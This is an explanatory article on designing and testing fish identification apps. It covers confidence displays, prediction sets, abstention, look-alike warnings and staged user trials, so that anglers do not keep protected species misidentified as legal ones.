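Queensland Government's *Responsible fishing* advises anglers to keep fish in the water as much as possible and to photograph them there if they plan to release them. It also warns that injuries from expanding gas, which can stop a fish swimming back down, mainly affect fish caught deeper than about 20 m. Delay is especially harmful for some species, such as teraglin. The Queensland Government's guide to these injuries says it is essential to release teraglin quickly, and that fewer than half survive release even when caught from less than 50 m.

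A fisher may lose phone signal before running out of time to check a catch, and Queensland's photo identifier doesn't work without a signal. The app's rules are available offline, but the Queensland Government says the app needs a stable connection the first time someone opens it. iDfish identifies photographs offline but needs Wi-Fi for its initial download. Saved pictures of the look-alikes and their features work anywhere and are the more valuable check.

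### A procedure for a fish in hand

The preparation happens on land. The angler finds out which protected species resemble the fish they hope to catch, saves official pictures of the differences, and opens the app once to load the rules. Then, with a fish on the line:

1. Keep the fish in the water, in a knotless net if necessary, and consider whether a protected look-alike lives in the area. If you don't know, assume that one does.
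2. Examine the distinguishing feature before reading the app's label. For a possible mangrove jack, look in front of the eye and then at the scale rows. If either suggests a red bass, release the fish, whatever the app says.
3. If the features fit the legal species, look for independent evidence, such as the app's label or the opinion of a companion who hasn't heard yours. Take a second photograph only if it will show something the first one missed, and don't discard the first answer.
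4. Release the fish if the evidence conflicts, if you can't see the feature clearly, or if the fish is weakening while you decide. If no doubt remains, measure it and check the bag limit before keeping it.

An angler can follow the last step without identifying the fish. A fish that might be a no-take species shouldn't wait in a bucket or icebox while someone looks for a phone signal. A hunter who can't see the distinguishing feature because of distance or poor light shouldn't shoot.

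## Designing and testing the result screen

To check a fish properly, an angler has to remember to look at its face before reading the label. A designer can build some of that procedure into the result screen, but most such additions take time or lead people to reject some correct labels. Few experiments have tested them on people identifying animals.

### Percentages, words or colours

A percentage lets anglers set their own thresholds according to what they would lose from a wrong identification. Words such as "likely" are quicker to read but too vague for that. Colours are also too vague, and they can mislead. A green bar beside "red bass, 97%" means the app is confident, but an angler could easily read it as permission to keep the fish.

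*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends numbers where people expect statistical information, and otherwise categories they already understand or, where possible, suggestions they can act on. A fishing app could show "Check in front of the eye" in large type with the confidence percentage underneath.

Vague wording may only make people more cautious about everything. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. If "might be a mangrove jack" had the same effect, anglers would release more fish of both species.

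Numeric confidence scores also have drawbacks. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, reports that low scores reduced agreement with the AI and lengthened diagnosis, while high scores slightly lowered performance. But *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the AI's correctness, while visual explanations did not.

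The best format may depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles and on written logic questions from a law school admission test, with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right 60% of the time. On the puzzles, people who saw a probability for every option were right 60.5% of the time, but no kind of support was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. People with probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for people with AI-written explanations, though this difference could be due to chance. Explanations were clearly better on the written questions, where people who saw them were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for people who saw probabilities.

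Identifying a fish from a photograph is more like the puzzles, and working out whether a closure applies is more like the written questions, so a designer could try showing probabilities for the species and a written explanation for the rule. Explaining the species label might only make anglers more confident in it. When the same researchers showed 27 people the AI's answer to a puzzle and then an explanation, the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

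### One label or a list

A list shows the angler which other species to rule out. The simplest kind has a fixed length, such as the top three. A prediction set varies in length because its developers build it, usually with a method called conformal prediction, to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

Suppose the developers have 199 expert-checked photographs that they didn't use in training. They score each one by subtracting the true species' share from 1, so the score is high if the model gave the true species a low share. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 190th, because 95% of 200 (199 + 1) is 190. If that score is 0.92, the app lists every species with a share above 8%. In the earlier example, with shares of 84%, 11% and 4%, it would list mangrove jack and red bass. For a clearer photograph, with shares of 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%, it would list only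 mangrove jack.

For new photographs of the same kind, at least 95% of these lists will contain the right species on average. But if red bass made up 5% of the photographs, the app could leave red bass off every list and still reach 95%. Developers can prevent this by using photographs of red bass alone to set a separate cut-off, low enough that 95% of them would have red bass on the list. However, more photographs of mangrove jack would then also come with a red bass warning.

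Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared prediction sets with top-three lists that contained the right answer about equally often. They gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming objects that appeared for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. People with prediction sets were more accurate on all three. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% with top-three lists. The sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 options, and a set with one option indicated that the model was fairly sure. The sets did not consistently save time. The trial had no group that saw a single label, and on two of the tasks the model's top answer was right more often than people using the sets.

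A second experiment did include single labels. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, recruited 600 people to label everyday photographs, many of them heavily distorted. People could search a large catalogue of labels, so they weren't limited to the AI's suggestions. On easy distorted photographs, they were right 89.6% of the time with one label, 85.7% with ten and 79.5% with a prediction set. On hard ones, the results depended on the length of the set:

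| What people saw | Hard photographs with shorter sets (average 30 labels) | Hard photographs with longer sets (average 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| One label with a score | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Ten labels with scores | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

A single label made people less accurate than no AI on both kinds of hard photograph. The prediction set helped on one kind and made little difference on the other. But the sets came without scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a list from the effect of missing percentages. A list of 30 names would also be too long to read on a boat. A fishing app that covers few species would show much shorter lists, and it would do better to decline to answer if a list became long.

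*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites experiments in which these lists improved accuracy over single labels, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to act on a list is not well defined. An angler who sees only "mangrove jack, red bass" can't tell whether the odds are even or 20 to 1, so the app should show the percentages as well.

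### Declining to answer

By abstaining, the system avoids showing the angler a label that is likely to be wrong. Researchers call it deferral when the system hands the decision to a person. Experiments have found that people decide differently after a deferral than they would have with no AI involved, though developers often assume there is no difference.

The early evidence comes from wildlife photographs. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used a classifier that decided whether camera-trap images from the Serengeti contained an animal. It deferred on images with middling scores, about 1% of the total. The researchers showed 80 of these images to 198 people, having chosen them so that the classifier's guess was right on exactly half. They varied whether each person saw that guess and whether a message said that the AI had deferred:

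| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No message about deferral | 58.4% right | about 56% right |
| Message that the AI deferred | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

The message helped, perhaps because people concentrated harder once they knew the image was difficult. Showing the classifier's guess did harm. Without the message, a wrong guess lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points compared with no information, while a right guess raised it by only 5.1 points. Images that were difficult for the classifier tended to be difficult for people too, so people were less able to recognize a wrong guess.

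Even with the best message, participants were only 12 points above chance. An app that can't identify a fish should therefore help the angler decide, by describing what to look for and advising release if the angler can't see it.

A newer trial found a risk when an AI withholds only part of its answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. For half the clinicians, the AI replaced its wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you", along with a few right ones to make the system realistic. On the conditions where the AI was usually wrong, the results were:

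| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments, but it did not stop clinicians from missing needed ones. The clinicians had confirmed that a condition might still be present when the AI withheld its prediction, yet some may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the change. Clinicians who had used such tools before missed few extra treatments, though they also differed from the others in age and training.

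The equivalent mistake on a fishing app would be to show "mangrove jack, 84%" and hide red bass because its score was too uncertain. An angler could take the missing name to mean the app had ruled out red bass. If an app withholds anything, it should withhold the whole identification and still name the protected species.

Abstention can also change how people respond to the next label. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision but gave the other no advice on two of the first six. On the last two, both groups received sound advice that differed from their first choice. People who rated their own expertise highly accepted this advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it had always advised. Everyone else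 accepted it 68.1% of the time with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Part of this result may come from the group without abstentions, which got a recommendation for a different but equally good option where the other group got no advice. That may have annoyed confident people and put them off later advice. All the advice was sound, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people reject bad advice. A skilled angler who became more willing to accept every later label would also be more willing to accept the wrong ones.

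### Naming the protected look-alike

An app could show "Red bass: no take" beside every "mangrove jack" label, even when the classifier assigns red bass very little confidence or doesn't have it on its list. This only requires a table of look-alike pairs, which fisheries staff could update along with the fishing rules. The screen should show pictures of both species' faces, since correct pictures of the wrong species helped persuade expert birders to abandon correct identifications.

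No published trial seems to have tested such a warning with anglers. The closest evidence concerns disagreement among several AIs. In Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, people predicted incomes, reoffending or the outcome of speed dates, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and answered again. With three AIs, the advice was either unanimous or split two to one:

| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous | Switched to a right majority: split | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: split |
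|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When a single AI dissented, people were much more likely to resist wrong advice, but also more likely to reject right advice. The researchers didn't assign the disagreements at random, and the AIs probably disagreed more on hard cases, so dissent may not have caused the whole difference.

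The income figures can illustrate the trade-off for fish. Suppose 100 anglers each think they have a red bass, the app says "mangrove jack", and the app is right 90 times. If they behave like people facing unanimous advice, they release nine legal fish and keep about eight protected ones. That costs about $8,350, using the earlier losses of $1,000 for each protected fish kept and $50 for each legal fish released. If they behave like people facing split advice, they release about 49 legal fish and keep four protected ones, which costs $6,430. The warning would be worth having even though anglers would release about 40 more legal fish. Releasing all 100 fish would cost even less, $4,500, because the 90% chance that a fish is legal is below the 95.2% threshold for keeping it.

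Anglers may stop reading a warning that appears for every fish. The app could show it only where a look-alike species lives, as long as the range maps also include areas where the species might live.

### Asking for the angler's answer first

Users who choose a species before seeing the AI's label can compare the two. Asking them to choose first is one of several prompts known as cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these prompts to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. It notes that the prompts that reduced over-reliance most were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome.

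Results since then have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that these prompts reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, but also cites a trial with 373 participants in which three of the prompts failed. Participants in that trial judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and the prompts did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The prompts may also work poorly for anglers who want a quick answer.

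Another prompt, a "think the opposite" exercise, asks people to question themselves. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Are You Really Sure?* and found that it brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but was more demanding and less popular than no exercise. Feedback on how well their confidence matched their results also improved the match. When the researchers combined this kind of training with AI advice, people rejected fewer right answers but accepted just as many wrong ones. For an angler, accepting a wrong "mangrove jack" label is the more serious mistake.

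Asking anglers to name the species before showing them the app's result takes a few seconds and can harden a wrong opinion, especially one that lets them keep the fish. It would probably be better to ask what they see. An angler can answer "Is there a pit in front of the eye?" without committing to a species, and so can a beginner who has never heard of a red bass.

### Requiring a feature check before the rules

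The strictest version of that question appears after the label and before the rules. The app displays "possible mangrove jack", shows close-ups of both faces, and gives the size limit only after the angler chooses the face that matches the fish. If the angler chooses the face with the pit, or "I can't tell", the app advises releasing the fish.

Explanations should work best when the AI's answer is easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Comparing two pictures of a face is easier than identifying a snapper from scratch. The sparrow experiment, in which some people could correct the AI's list of features, only weakly supports this idea.

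In the earlier example of a reef where the protected species was common, looking for the feature cut the number of protected fish kept from 160 to about three, but also meant releasing 58 legal ones. This result depends on every angler looking. If a third of anglers tapped the answer that unlocked the rules without looking, they would keep about 53 of the 160 protected fish, and the total kept by all anglers would be about 55. Randomly swapping the positions of the two pictures would make careless tapping less effective, since anglers couldn't learn which side to press.

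The check must also be short enough for anglers to answer while the fish is in the water. The app should let users search the rules by species, so that someone who already knows the fish can find its size limit without going through the identifier.

### Setting the cut-off by legal risk

Many classifiers use one cut-off for every species. If the top score is above 90%, for example, the app shows the label, and otherwise it shows nothing. A legal-risk rule considers what would happen if each possible species were the real one. Let p(i) be the probability of each species that the angler may not keep, L(i) the loss from keeping it, p(legal) the total probability of the species that the angler may keep, and L_R the loss from releasing a legal fish. Keeping the fish costs less on average when

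p(1) × L(1) + p(2) × L(2) + … < p(legal) × L_R

With one protected species, this is the action threshold again. The table compares the two rules for legal species A and C and protected species B, using the same losses of $1,000 and $50:

| Shares | Single cut-off of 90% | Average loss if kept | Average loss if released | Legal-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 55%, C 44%, B 1% | No answer | $10 | $49.50 | Low risk: "A or C" |
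| A 92%, B 8% | "A" | $80 | $46 | Check the feature or release |
| B 60%, A 40% | No answer | $600 | $20 | Release |

With the single cut-off, the screen gives no answer about the first fish, although both likely species are legal, and shows the second as A without a warning, although the risk is too high. The right advice for the same photograph can also change. If keeping B brought a loss of only $200, keeping the second fish would cost $16 on average, less than releasing it. During a closure that covered A, the right advice for the first fish would be to release it.

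*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested a different rule on its visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the gap between the top two probabilities was large enough, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The researchers applied it afterwards to the answers of people who had seen the same probabilities and decided for themselves. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for those people. A gap rule suits puzzles, where all wrong answers are equally bad. Here it would accept the AI's answer more readily for the second fish, with a gap of 84 points, than for the first, with a gap of 11.

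A legal-risk rule needs calibrated percentages for every species and current regulations for the place, date and length of the fish. It also fails if the protected species in a lookalike pair isn't on the classifier's list, so the app should always require the feature check for those pairs, regardless of the percentages.

### What to measure

A designer who asks only whether anglers trust the app, or how often they agree with it, could mistake a persuasive screen for a safe one. Four measures are more useful:

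| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Wrong-label acceptance | Wrong labels that people accept, divided by all wrong labels shown |
| Right-label rejection | Right labels that people reject, divided by all right labels shown |
| Checking rate | Labels after which people examine the fish or use another source, divided by all labels shown |
| Unlawful retention | Fish that people keep illegally, divided by all fish that it would be illegal to keep |

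Testers should split each measure by the confidence score on the screen. Suppose a new design cuts acceptance of wrong labels from 60% to 20% when the screen shows 60% confidence, but people still accept 90% of wrong labels when it shows 97%. With equal numbers of each, overall acceptance falls from 75% to 55%. Testers who looked only at the overall figure would miss that the design had no effect on the wrong labels people accept most often.

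The checking rate is the hardest to record, because participants can open a reference picture without looking at it. Testers could film participants' hands and eyes, or borrow a method from *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025). In that study, participants saw a distorted image with an AI's label and confidence score, then chose either to follow the AI or to classify the image themselves on a new screen without the label. The share who chose to classify it themselves is a clear measure of how often people do their own work, though having to make this choice interrupts them more than a real app would.

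As in the sparrow experiment, wrong-label acceptance alone overstates the app's influence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used a pair of ratios that deal with this. Both need the person's answer before and after seeing the AI's, and both count only cases where the first answer differed from the AI's:

relative AI reliance = times people switched to the AI's right answer / times their first answer was wrong and the AI was right

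relative self-reliance = times people kept their right answer / times their first answer was right and the AI was wrong

Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100%. When Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had advice from one AI, their relative AI reliance was 59% for predicting income and 36% for predicting reoffending, while their relative self-reliance was 49% and 73%. Participants may have stuck to their own answers more on reoffending because the researchers had reminded them of the real consequences of those predictions.

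The ratios can't replace the other measures. Suppose testers show people 120 red bass that the app labels "mangrove jack". In 50 cases the person first says "red bass", and in 20 of those they keep that answer, so relative self-reliance is 40%. In the other 70 cases the person first says "mangrove jack", and in five of those they change their mind after looking again. People therefore accept 95 of the 120 wrong labels, or 79%. If they release 15 of those 95 fish because they still feel unsure, they illegally keep 80, or 67% of the original 120. A better screen might lower the share kept illegally without changing relative self-reliance, by persuading people who can't identify the fish to let it go.

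Asking participants for their own answer before they see the label may make them more careful. If the screen being tested doesn't normally ask for one, the trial should include some participants who see the label straight away.

### How many wrong labels a test needs

Suppose people accept 30% of wrong labels with the current screen, and the designer hopes a new one will halve that to 15%. By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level). A standard formula gives the number of wrong labels that each group must see:

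n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.0225, or about 118 wrong labels per group. If the app is wrong 10% of the time, each group must make about 1,180 identifications to see that many, for a total of about 2,360.

Smaller improvements need far larger tests. Detecting a fall in wrong-label acceptance from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250 wrong labels per group. The test must also be large enough to detect harm, such as a rise in right-label rejection from 5% to 10%. That would take about 430 right labels per group, which the 1,180 identifications would easily supply. Reporting wrong-label acceptance reliably in three confidence bands would take 118 wrong labels in each band, or 354 per group.

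The formula assumes that the trials are independent. They aren't if the same person sees several wrong labels, because a careful person will tend to catch most of them and a hurried one will miss most of them. Testers can allow for this by multiplying n by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of wrong labels each person sees and r is the correlation between one person's responses. With six wrong labels each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2, so each group needs 236 wrong labels, or about 40 people. Using the same few fish for everyone creates a similar problem, because one unusually obvious red bass could affect the whole result.

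### Staging the trial

Waiting for real offences would take much longer. On the reef where protected fish made up 5% of the catch, the app labelled a protected fish as legal once in every 100 fish caught, so each group would have to catch about 11,800 fish to produce 118 of these mistakes. An expert would have to examine every fish, including those anglers released. Letting people kill protected fish to count their mistakes would also be hard to justify.

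In a staged trial, testers show anglers specimens that experts have already identified and ask what they would do with each one. A museum or fisheries agency might supply frozen or preserved fish, much as interviewers in Idaho used mounted trout. Preserved fish may lose their colour, so testers should choose specimens that still have their distinguishing features. They should also include several of each species.

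The testers control how often the app is wrong, but a high error rate could make people unusually suspicious. They could instead show each person 20 fish with two wrong labels, which matches an app that errs 10% of the time. With the same correlation of 0.2, the multiplier falls to 1.2 and each group needs 142 wrong labels, or 71 people. That is more people than with six wrong labels each, but the test is closer to using the real app.

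The wrong labels should be mistakes the app actually made on photographs of those specimens, shown with the scores it gave. In Bondi and colleagues' study, participants did worse on images the classifier had got wrong, even when they couldn't see its guess. Randomly attaching wrong names to fish that are easy to identify would therefore make the app's mistakes look easier to catch than they are.

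Participants should be anglers of varying skill. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices. Testers should randomly assign people to the old screen, the new screen or no app. If they want to know which feature works, they should change one at a time. To imitate the stakes, they could take $1 from a participant's bonus for each protected fish kept and five cents for each legal fish released, which preserves the ratio of 20 to 1. A 30-second limit and glare or spray would add pressure. At the end, testers should tell participants the correct species so that they don't leave believing a wrong label.

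Even a well-staged trial doesn't reproduce an angler's desire to keep a fish after a long day without a catch. Once a design has done well in dockside trials, observers could go fishing with a small number of anglers, record how long the checks take and whether people skip them, and step in before anyone keeps a protected fish.
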